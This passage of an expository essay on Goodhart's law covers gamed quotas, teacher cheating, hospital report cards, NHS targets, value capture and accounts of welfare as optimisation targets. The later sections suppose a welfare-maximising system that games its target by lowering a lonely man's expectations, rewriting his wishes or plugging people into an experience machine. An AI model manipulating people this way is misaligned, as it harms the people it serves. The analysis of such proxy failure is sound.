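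After complaints that the quota took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen switched immediately, while 15 kept enforcing the old quota until the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare staff under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by about 29 per person per month, about 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

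Under the multitask model, the extra sales would come from the time salespeople no longer spent filling the quota. But they may also have used the assistant better, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The sales figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from only eight branches.

Similar behaviour has appeared at larger companies. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. Evidently, a measure can become a target even if no manager declares it one. Fortune reported in July that both companies had soon dropped the tracking because staff were giving AI tools useless tasks. Gong and colleagues point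 out that press accounts cannot show how common such gaming is.

### Falsifying the record

Some Chicago teachers raised their pupils' test scores by cheating, for instance by changing answers on the answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for signs of this in the results of more than 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999. One sign was a large jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually poor result the next year, since pupils cannot retain what they never learned. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions.

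These signs are almost unrelated in ordinary classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms showed both than one would expect without cheating. They estimated that serious cheating took place in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on how strictly they defined the signs. The true figure is probably higher, because the method detected cheating less than 60% of the time when they simulated it by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class. When they simulated good teaching that raised scores by as much, the method wrongly flagged it as cheating in only 2% of cases.

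In spring 2002 the school system let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the normal exam. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the year before, in the test's standard units.

| Classrooms | Gain on the normal exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
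| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The citywide average gain on the normal exam was 14.3. The likely cheaters had gained twice that, but their advantage disappeared on the retest, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs.

The amount of cheating also depended on what the scores were for. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used them to see how a child was getting on. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could close a school that didn't improve enough and dismiss or reassign its staff. Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. This fits Campbell's view that relying on an indicator increases the pressure to corrupt it, although most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating even after the reform.

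### Selecting easier cases

A surgeon can improve her mortality figures by turning away high-risk patients, without falsifying anything or operating any better. Suppose she operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 10 who each have an 11% risk. Her expected death rate is 2%. If she turns the ten away, it falls to 1%.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the database records. For example, it may list two patients as diabetic when one has a much more severe case. Surgeons also treat too few patients for chance to even out, so a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

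Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared the two states with the rest of the country, using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They studied patients who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose their bypass patients, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues judged how ill patients had been by their hospital costs and days in hospital in the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients showed no such fall.

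The healthier heart attack patients received more bypass operations and benefited slightly. Those who had been in hospital the year before did worse, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards also led to more of the sickest heart attack patients going to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues take as a sign of better care. They still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

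Earlier researchers had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues reply that these researchers studied only patients who had the operation. If surgeons stop operating on the sickest people, deaths after surgery can fall while more people die without it. Their study avoids this problem but covers only two states, and its evidence is weaker on deaths than on readmissions. Mortality among sicker patients clearly rose under one assumption about when New York's report cards took effect, but not under the other.

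### Meeting the letter of the target

People can also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose even when all the records are accurate. From 2001 the English government gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and collect evidence on it from audits, inspections and surveys.

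One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Another target limited stays in accident and emergency departments to four hours. Some departments left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, and as a result patients in many areas could no longer book further ahead.

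In a third of English ambulance trusts, someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One large English hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Managers may also hold back when they could do better. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but not by 25%. Bevan and Hood call this the ratchet effect. They also fear that gaming spreads, because honest managers see others rewarded for it and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, but nobody checked the figures systematically, so the true extent of gaming is unknown.

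### Targets that worked

The English regime also provides some of the best evidence that targets can succeed. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming in. These are the hospitals' own figures. For 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were seen that quickly. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so the improvement was probably real but smaller than the official figures suggest.

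Waits for planned admissions fell too. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. This doesn't prove that the targets were responsible, because England may have been improving anyway. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) therefore examined whether waits fell by more in England than in Scotland after the regime began. They chose Scotland because it had the same kind of health system without the same targets. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, they showed that the policy lowered waiting times.

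Waiting times had an advantage over test scores as a target, because patients want a shorter wait for its own sake, while a high test score does little for a pupil who hasn't learned anything. A hospital can still shorten one patient's wait in a way that harms another, as happened to the eye patients.

Sanctions seem to have mattered as well. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%, though "corrected" times account for some of the rise. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the countries of the UK, which shared the eight-minute target, though only England tied it to star ratings.

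Stronger sanctions made English managers reduce waits, but they increased cheating in Chicago. Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, thinks the English regime worked by focusing managers' effort on waiting times. The multitask model predicts this focus, and also that the work they neglect for it will suffer. A strong target is easier to justify when the unmeasured work matters less or when someone else is protecting it.

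People also need the means to meet a target. The Nuffield Trust's *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients’ rights to timely care* reports that the NHS last met most of its waiting-time targets in 2015. It argues that a relentless focus on targets, without the money and capacity to meet them, has been a distraction from policies that could have reduced waits.

### When the incentive changes the act

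An incentive can also backfire when the measure is sound. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. According to an early draft of the paper, they counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks, charging parents 10 shekels per child if they were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents increased significantly and did not fall again after they removed the fine.

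Economists call this motivational crowding-out, because an outside incentive displaces a reason that people already had. Before the fine, many parents probably hurried to avoid imposing on a teacher by coming late. The usual explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise it, is that the fine turned the extra childcare into something parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves suggest that a penalty may change what people know about their situation. Parents might infer from a small fine, for example, that lateness is not very serious.

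Goodhart's law does not describe this case. Lateness was what the centres wanted to reduce, and the count of late parents was as accurate during the fine as before it. Nobody hid a late arrival, and the count rose because more parents came late. Parents also did not begin to care about the count for its own sake, as people sometimes do with a score. When a target fails through Goodhart's law, the number usually looks better than the reality and a better measure may help, but a better measure would have made no difference in Haifa.

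The way an authority presents a fine may matter more. A French city also fined late parents, but lateness did not increase there as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in the planning, told them about the trouble lateness caused the staff, and set fines that rose with the length of the delay and the family's income. With so many differences between the two cases, it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

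Crowding-out could also make a bonus more harmful than the multitask model predicts, because the model treats the teacher's enjoyment of her work as fixed. In the earlier example, she spent four hours a week on untested lessons because she wanted to do the job properly. If a bonus for test results made those lessons feel like unpaid extra work, she might cut them by more than one hour for every two she added elsewhere.

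## When people adopt the measure as their own goal

Some people come to care about the score itself, unlike a Chicago teacher who corrected her pupils' answer sheets but still knew that they hadn't learned the material. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two old friends who both wore Fitbits. She had hoped for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends refused to go to the opera because it would not give them enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

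Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simpler, explicit version of one of them, often a number supplied by an institution. The person adopts this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

People can use a measure heavily without value capture. A woman might aim for a daily step count but ask herself every few months whether her body feels better, and change the goal if it doesn't. She still judges the goal by her own idea of health. But someone who buys a tracker hoping its targets will replace their own idea of health undergoes value capture if the plan works, because Nguyen's definition includes voluntary cases.

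Sometimes the measure replaces the old value completely, as when a person enters a career for the joy of it and ends up caring only about the money. In what Nguyen calls application capture, the person still describes their values the same way. An academic may still say that she cares about truth, but judge each of her articles by the rank of the journal that printed it. Nguyen's 2026 book on scoring opens with his own experience of journal rankings, retold in *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

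### Gaming, surrogation and capture

Suppose a man straps his step counter to his dog to earn a discount on his health insurance. He is gaming the measure and knows it. A manager sees that her staff are taking more steps and reports that they have become healthier. She has mistaken the measure for health, and a doctor could correct her. A retired man gives up swimming, which he loves, because his step counter does not record it. He may understand that steps are not health, but he has made taking steps his goal.

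The manager's mistake is called surrogation, a term Choi, Hecht and Tayler introduced in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In two experiments, they found that managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Managers continued to make the mistake after the incentive was removed, which suggests that they were not only responding to pay. In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), they found less surrogation among managers who had chosen the strategy themselves, but not among those who had only deliberated about it.

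Later experiments mostly agree that performance pay makes surrogation worse. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to read a short business case and make decisions as the company's managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. The study found no difference between cases describing a controlling company and a flexible one, but with about 20 people per group it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Surrogation*, a paper on the roles of measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even without performance pay.

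Gaming a measure may also lead to surrogation. In a 2019 experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, people who distorted their decisions to earn a bonus tended to change their beliefs about the measure, perhaps to avoid feeling inconsistent. Asking people to explain their decisions reduced both the distortion and the surrogation (*Let Me Explain!*, Strategic Finance).

These experiments show how readily people can substitute a measure for a goal. They are weaker evidence about value capture, because someone making decisions about a company they have just read about probably has few values of their own at stake.

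Nguyen's main evidence for capture comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, applicants often read about a school's mission, talked to people or visited, and had to consider what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants relied on them. Schools also abandoned distinctive missions, but their administrators may have done so only because a lower rank meant fewer donations and students. Nguyen thinks the applicants' own values changed, because most seemed to care about rank for its own sake. This is plausible but hard to establish from the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied. Employers care about rank too, so an applicant who says "best" may mean "most likely to get me a job".

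### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen argues that people do better with values they have fitted to their own lives. Institutions design measures for many people to use in many places, so no one person can adjust them. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own goal therefore hands over part of the work of directing her life, and loses the better-fitting values she would have developed by doing that work herself.

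Nguyen's example of fitting is rock climbing. At first he tried to climb ever harder routes on the standard difficulty scale, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them with as much control as he could, and came home restored. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he treats such feelings as evidence. A person tries out a goal and takes interest or boredom as a sign of whether it suits them.

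One objection is that some ready-made values are good ones. A driver who adopts the rule never to drink before driving gains nothing by tailoring it to his personality. Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong, and he accepts that people get most of their values from others. A friend taught him to love jazz, but he then worked out for himself what he loved in it. He also accepts that an exact, shared target may be worth adopting, even though it fits each person less well, when the aim is to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate a population.

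This answers the objection for public goals, but private goals can raise the same problem. A man recovering from a heart attack may find his prescribed walks boring, and if he treats boredom as evidence against the goal, he may stop walking. Adjusting values according to how they feel works better for hobbies and careers than for goals whose benefits a person cannot feel, or will not feel for years.

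### Measures made for many people

Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why institutional measures resist adjustment. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record and add up acres without knowing anything about the soil, but learns less about how many people the land can feed.

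A teacher's written comments can address what a future nurse or journalist needs to learn, but an admissions officer cannot sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet, as they can with grades. Nguyen concludes that replacing a bad metric with a better one is unlikely to help, because the features that make a metric useful to a large institution make it a poor fit for individuals.

But clear measures do help people act and cooperate. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, defends them by arguing that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Nguyen agrees that large groups need clear targets. He gives a slightly fictionalised example in which humanities departments at his university joined forces against budget cuts and agreed to seek 5% more academic posts and, over a longer period, 20% more representation of people of colour. He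 also wanted to push for creativity in new appointments, but nobody could track that over the years. The departments wrote these targets themselves, so this was not value capture. Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for cases where such shared targets come to dominate a person's own thinking.

He proposes what he calls value federalism, after the division of powers between national and local government. People would keep standard measures for the projects that need them and settle other values alone or in small groups. This is a fairly modest conclusion, since a university can still count its posts as long as its philosophers don't start to value philosophy by the number of posts it brings.

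The claim that a person can't adjust a measure is also truer of some measures than others. A law school applicant can't change the formula used to rank schools. A Fitbit's owner can't change what the device counts as a step, but she can set her own step goal and choose when to wear it.

### Choosing to be captured

People often adopt measures freely. They buy fitness trackers because they want to exercise and know that they won't do it without a push, so a tracker that works arguably gives them more control over their lives. Nguyen replies that the harm comes from the content of the borrowed value and remains even if the person agreed to it. He compares the choice to accepting a software licence, where the user consents but can only accept or reject the terms as a whole.

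Nguyen has changed his mind about how to describe the harm. In *Value Capture*, a talk given before he published the paper, Nguyen (2021) said that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy. In the paper, he reports that an early version of that argument failed in the face of feminist philosophers' criticisms of idealised pictures of the autonomous person. He now leaves open whether directing one's own life is good in itself, and argues only that it leads to better values. His argument therefore gives little reason to object to a borrowed value that suits someone perfectly. It may also be sensible for a person to accept a value that suits her less well in return for motivation, as long as she knows what she will be giving up.

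Experiments on personal tracking suggest that people often don't know how tracking an activity will affect their enjoyment of it. Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, offered people a count of their steps, of the pages they read or of the shapes they coloured in. The count was wanted by 88% for steps, 74% for pages and 70% for shapes. They predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable and would not affect their enjoyment of reading or colouring.

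Etkin found otherwise in six main experiments. In the first, students coloured in shapes for ten minutes, and half of them saw a running count of the shapes they had finished. Nobody's pay depended on the number. Students who saw the count coloured 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others, but they enjoyed it less and used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative. In the walking experiments, participants wore pedometers for the day, and Etkin taped the comparison group's shut. In the first walking experiment, participants outside the comparison group could decline to wear a pedometer, and Etkin excluded the four who did. The table shows average enjoyment in five of the experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

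| Activity | Participants | Without a count | With a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 students | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| Walking, tracking optional | 95 students | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Walking, asked to check the count | 100 students | 5.21 | 4.47 |
| Reading | 236 online adults | 5.64 | 5.27 |
| Reading, checking the count optional | 66 students | 5.37 | 4.68 |

Two of these differences, for colouring and for the online readers, narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, but all five are in the same direction. In the second walking experiment, people who saw their step count also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, scoring 4.59 against 5.18 for those who didn't see it.

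Etkin argues that a count reduces enjoyment because it makes a pleasant activity feel like work. The remaining experiment, with 310 students, supports this. The count reduced enjoyment when Etkin described reading as fun or said nothing about it, but not when Etkin described it as useful and educational. Distraction is a less likely cause, because in a repeat of the colouring experiment, the group with the counter still enjoyed colouring less than a comparison group that saw a letter change after each shape.

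The extra effort may not last once the count is removed. When Etkin removed the page counter for the final two minutes of a reading session, people who had seen it read 3.75 pages, while the others read 4.20. In the smallest experiment, 27% of those who could check a count chose to keep reading, compared with 48% of the rest. Etkin reports this gap as significant, but a standard test on those percentages gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

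Pettinico and Milne (2017) view tracking more favourably. In *Living by the numbers*, they found that it increased motivation in several areas of life, and they encourage firms to build it into products meant to change behaviour. This is consistent with Etkin's findings, since her participants also did more while enjoying it less. For someone who walks to lower his blood pressure, that could be worthwhile. But Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found across studies with 8,101 participants that people prefer to track the behaviour they consider more important, so they may lose enjoyment in activities that matter to them.

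### Asking a captured person

Etkin's experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, which is probably too short for anyone's values to change. The participants still cared about enjoying themselves, so Etkin could discover the harm done by counting by asking how much they had enjoyed themselves.

A further experiment with 300 people suggests what may happen once someone has adopted the number as a goal. Etkin told half of them to read as many pages as possible. A page count again reduced enjoyment for those without this goal, but it seemed to increase enjoyment for those with it, although the evidence for this increase was weak. These readers were given the goal for only one session, but Nguyen expects something similar from people who have made a metric their own. With a simple goal, they know what to do and how well they are doing, which is pleasant. He points out that such people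 can be energetic and wholehearted, and feel no inner conflict.

If a researcher had asked John and Shelley whether they were satisfied with their holiday, they might sincerely have said yes because they had met their step goal every day. Their answer would have reflected their new goal, so it would not have revealed what the Fitbits had displaced. The researcher could instead compare the holiday with what they had wanted before they bought the Fitbits. But people also change their values for good reasons, so what they used to want is not always a better guide to how well their lives are going.

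## Which account of welfare could serve as a target

Whether the Fitbits made John and Shelley's holiday worse depends on what makes a life go well. If only enjoyment counts, their pleasure in meeting the step goal made up for some of what they missed. If getting what they want counts, the answer depends on whether we judge by their old wishes or their new ones. If art and friendship are good for people whatever they want, missing the opera was a loss even though neither minded.

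The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in dividing the standard accounts of welfare into hedonism, desire satisfaction views and objective list views. All three concern what is good in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it buys. They also concern what is good *for* the person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, giving to charity may be morally good without making the giver's life go better.

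The accounts often recommend different acts. Suppose a retired man has seen hardly anyone since he quarrelled with his closest friend two years ago. A system that looks after his welfare could arrange medication that raises his mood. It could lower his expectations of friendship by often reminding him that many men his age have few friends and manage well. Or it could help him repair the friendship, which would mean some painful weeks of apologising and going back over the quarrel.

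### Pleasure

According to hedonism, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration, so a hedonist can in principle calculate a person's welfare by adding up the values of their experiences. Suppose the medication would make each of the man's weeks 3 points more pleasant than now, and lower expectations would make each week 1 point more pleasant. Repairing the friendship would make the first eight weeks 4 points less pleasant than now and every later week 4 points more pleasant.

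| Act | Total gain after one year | Total gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 156 | 312 |
| Lower expectations | 52 | 104 |
| Repaired friendship | 144 | 352 |

A hedonist who looks one year ahead should choose the medication. Over two years, trying to repair the friendship is better, but only if the friend is fairly sure to forgive the man. If a refusal would give him eight bad weeks and then leave him where he started, the attempt needs about a 90% chance of success to be better than the medication.

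A powerful optimiser would have better options than ordinary medication. Robert Nozick described an extreme option, the experience machine, in the 1970s. In his 1989 version, the machine can give someone any experiences they like for the rest of their life, and they do not remember plugging in. The lonely man could have the experience of a dozen devoted friends. Hedonism implies that he should plug in, but most people say they would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in one study and 71% in another. Philosophers long took this as decisive against hedonism, reasoning that so many people care about living in the real world because it is good for them.

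Later experiments weakened that argument. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, only 13% in one version chose to leave, though his samples were small. Dan Weijers asked students what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) argues that status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and risk aversion may explain the usual refusals. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study of the original thought experiment ignored its rules, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

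The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a thought experiment in which nobody is asked to switch lives. He compares a businessman whose family and colleagues love and respect him with one whose family and colleagues only pretend to. The deceived man never learns the truth, and the two men's experiences are identical. A system could do something similar for the lonely man by paying people to act as his friends. Hedonism implies that the pretence would be as good for him as real friendship, which is hard to believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral considerations distort such comparisons. A life of real contact also does some good for others, so people may rate it higher for that reason rather than because it is better for the person living it.

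The medication resembles another variant, in which a pill makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. Hindriks and Douven found that 53% of people would accept the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. People who took the pill would stay in touch with reality, but their feelings might not fit their situation. Similarly, the medication would leave the lonely man aware that his friend was gone, but he would mind less.

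The experience machine is therefore a stronger objection to hedonism as a target than as a theory of welfare. A hedonist can say that people who refuse to plug in are mistaken about their own good, but an optimiser acting on that view would put most of them into the machine against their will. The case for refusing is also weaker for someone whose life is going badly, since it seems reasonable for a person with chronic pain or depression to want to plug in.

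Adding up pleasure is a problematic way to measure welfare even without a machine. Suppose eighty years of human life are worth 100 points a year, or 8,000 points. By this measure, an oyster that feels one point of faint pleasure a year would have a better life if it lived for 8,001 years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. Critics have long replied that if quality is something other than pleasantness, Mill is no longer a hedonist.

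### Satisfied preferences

On the second account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In the standard version, the wish only has to come true. The person need not feel anything or even find out. If the man wants his friend to forgive him, a false report of forgiveness doesn't make his life go better. The account plausibly implies that most people would be worse off in the experience machine, since they want to live in the real world. But it also implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so.

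The difficulty is that a system can satisfy someone's wishes by changing them. Suppose the man has ten wishes and seven have come true. The other three are to have his friend back, company on Sundays and someone to ring in a crisis. If he repairs the friendship, he gets his friend back and someone to ring, but the friend lives too far away for Sundays, so nine of his ten wishes have come true. If the system instead persuades him to stop wanting all three, he has seven wishes and all of them have come true. A system that maximised the share of satisfied wishes would therefore persuade him.

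Counting satisfied wishes instead would favour the friendship, by nine to seven. A stronger optimiser could inflate that count too, by giving him twenty new wishes for things he already has. The system might count only the wishes he has now, but people sometimes outgrow their wishes for good reasons.

People also lower their wishes without any system persuading them to. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox finds it painful to want what he can't have, so he unconsciously stops wanting it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to judging welfare by happiness or satisfied desires, because someone hungry, ill and homeless may score well after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

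Ingrid Robeyns compares several definitions of adaptive preferences in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Elster's refers only to the psychological process. Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, and calls preferences adaptive when injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit has led someone not to want the items on it. Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive when it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and probably would not have formed in better ones.

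If the system talked the man out of wanting friends, the result would probably meet Khader's definition. It would not quite fit Elster's, because the change would come from someone else's plan rather than the man's own reaction to disappointment. This suggests that an account of welfare needs more than Elster's definition to explain what is wrong with the plan. Khader explains it with a standard of flourishing that does not depend on what the man wants, which takes her some way towards the third account.

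It is hard to say how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that their aspirations depended on their social background. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay. David Clark reviewed evidence from poorer countries and thought it gave the idea of adaptive preferences only limited support. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a lack of desire, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The same caution applies to a man who says he likes living alone, because he may really like it.

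### Objective goods

According to objective list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. Many lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed a list of positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one does), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On most lists, repairing the friendship is the best of the three acts. Medication adds at most some positive emotion, and lowering the man's expectations makes him less likely to gain anything on the list.

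The corresponding failure is a life full of goods that the person does not care about. A system that maximised such a list might enrol the man in Italian lessons, a book club and a parish committee, and keep him there because his knowledge, relationships and accomplishments were increasing, even if he hated every evening of it. Many people find it hard to see how something could benefit a person who does not enjoy it, and that is one of the main attractions of hedonism.

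A defender of objective lists could reply that a good counts only if the person takes some pleasure in it or endorses it. That would rule out the committee, but it would also give the optimiser a reason to make the man endorse it. Another reply is to aim at what Sen and Nussbaum call capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be, and let them choose. The man would then have the means to see people but could stay at home. Robeyns notes that this brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because someone may turn down a real opportunity after years of learning not to expect it. A system that lowers the risk of imposing goods on him therefore raises the risk that he will settle for too little.

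A list of goods also needs weights for its items. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that personal relationships and success in one's aims both contribute to a good life, but doubts that any theory could provide a general way to compare them, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people compare such things all the time, for example when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family. This shows people can compare particular options, but an optimiser would need to compare every option it might find.

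### Where the accounts agree

| Account | Favoured act | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Medication in the short run, perhaps friendship in the long run | How long the distress lasts and how likely the friend is to forgive him |
| Satisfied preferences | Friendship by his present wishes, lower expectations by his later ones | Which wishes count |
| Objective goods | Friendship | How much weight the list gives to his distress |

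The disagreement is smaller than the table suggests, because it comes partly from limiting the system to one act. If the medication gave the man enough energy to write to his friend, using it for that purpose would be good for him under all three accounts. The same is true of treating a depression so severe that he could neither enjoy anything nor pursue anything he wanted. A drug that left him too numb to feel pleasure and too listless to answer his friend's call would be bad for him under all three.

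The accounts differ most over acts that improve one thing by cutting it off from the others, such as the machine, the hired friends and the lowered expectations. Doctors and social workers have few such options, so they can often help someone without settling which account is right. A system that searches a much wider range of acts is more likely to find them, and its choice among them will depend on the account built into its target.

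### Asking people about their lives

Nobody can directly observe all of a person's pleasures, satisfied wishes or objective goods, so a welfare target usually relies on what people report. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes the main methods. The World Values Survey asks people "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days", on a scale from 1 to 10. Other researchers signal people at random moments to ask how they feel, or have them reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. One index uses these reconstructions to calculate the share of the day a person spends in a mainly unpleasant state.

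These answers are informative. People who say they are happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to die by suicide, and their friends and spouses tend to rate them as happy. But answers also vary with the wording and order of the questions and with the person's mood at the time.

The methods also measure different things. Sampling someone's feelings comes closest to what a hedonist wants to know. When people answer a life-satisfaction question, they judge their lives partly against what they expect. As a rough illustration, suppose the lonely man's answer equals 5, plus the companionship he has, minus the companionship he expects. If he has 2 units and expects 5, he answers 2. Repairing the friendship might raise his companionship to 5, which would raise his answer to 5. Lowering his expectations to 2 would also raise his answer to 5. A system that had only his answers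 could not distinguish these outcomes, and it would probably lower his expectations because that is easier.

Research on income suggests that expectations have a large effect on satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer report that two-thirds or more of the satisfaction from a rise in income disappears within about a year, as people come to expect more. People also adapt to misfortune. Average life satisfaction falls after a moderate disability but almost fully recovers within two years. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award less to an accident victim who adapts well than to one who does not. Maximising satisfaction seems to imply that it should, but the choice involves a question of fairness that we cannot settle by surveying people's satisfaction.

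### One question as a policy target

The economists Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball wrote a response to a paper that proposed wellbeing as the goal of government. Kimball's blog post *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* contains a passage on Goodhart's law that was left out of the final version. In it, they accept that a single question about happiness or life satisfaction probably captures more of what people care about than income does, but they object that it may give those things the wrong weights.

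Benjamin and colleagues take part of their evidence from a 2012 study of hypothetical choices. People were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that income matters to them more than the survey answers indicate, perhaps because they care about their children's future or about other people. A hedonist could instead conclude that people overvalue money and that the survey answers are right. Benjamin and colleagues treat people's own trade-offs as the standard, which favours the second account of welfare over the first. They add that the pattern persists in conditions that make other explanations less plausible.

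A survey question that weights the parts of welfare wrongly can still track welfare well until a government adopts it as a target. Suppose life satisfaction gives too little weight to the future. A well-meaning government with a limited budget will then look for the cheapest ways to raise satisfaction, and may spend too little on education. As it does so, satisfaction becomes a worse guide to what people care about. Cross and colleagues studied this mechanism, in which a proxy includes everything that matters but with the wrong relative weights.

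Benjamin and colleagues say that we can guarantee a target won't backfire only if we are sure it cannot rise while welfare falls. That is true, but no practical measure could meet that standard, and wrong weights often do limited damage. In the example of mood and friendship, counting mood three times as heavily as friendship still left the woman better off than when she started. The argument is a stronger objection to maximising the answers to a single question than to using the question at all. Benjamin and colleagues want governments to collect the data routinely, and they think an index combining many questions is promising, although it still has theoretical and practical problems.

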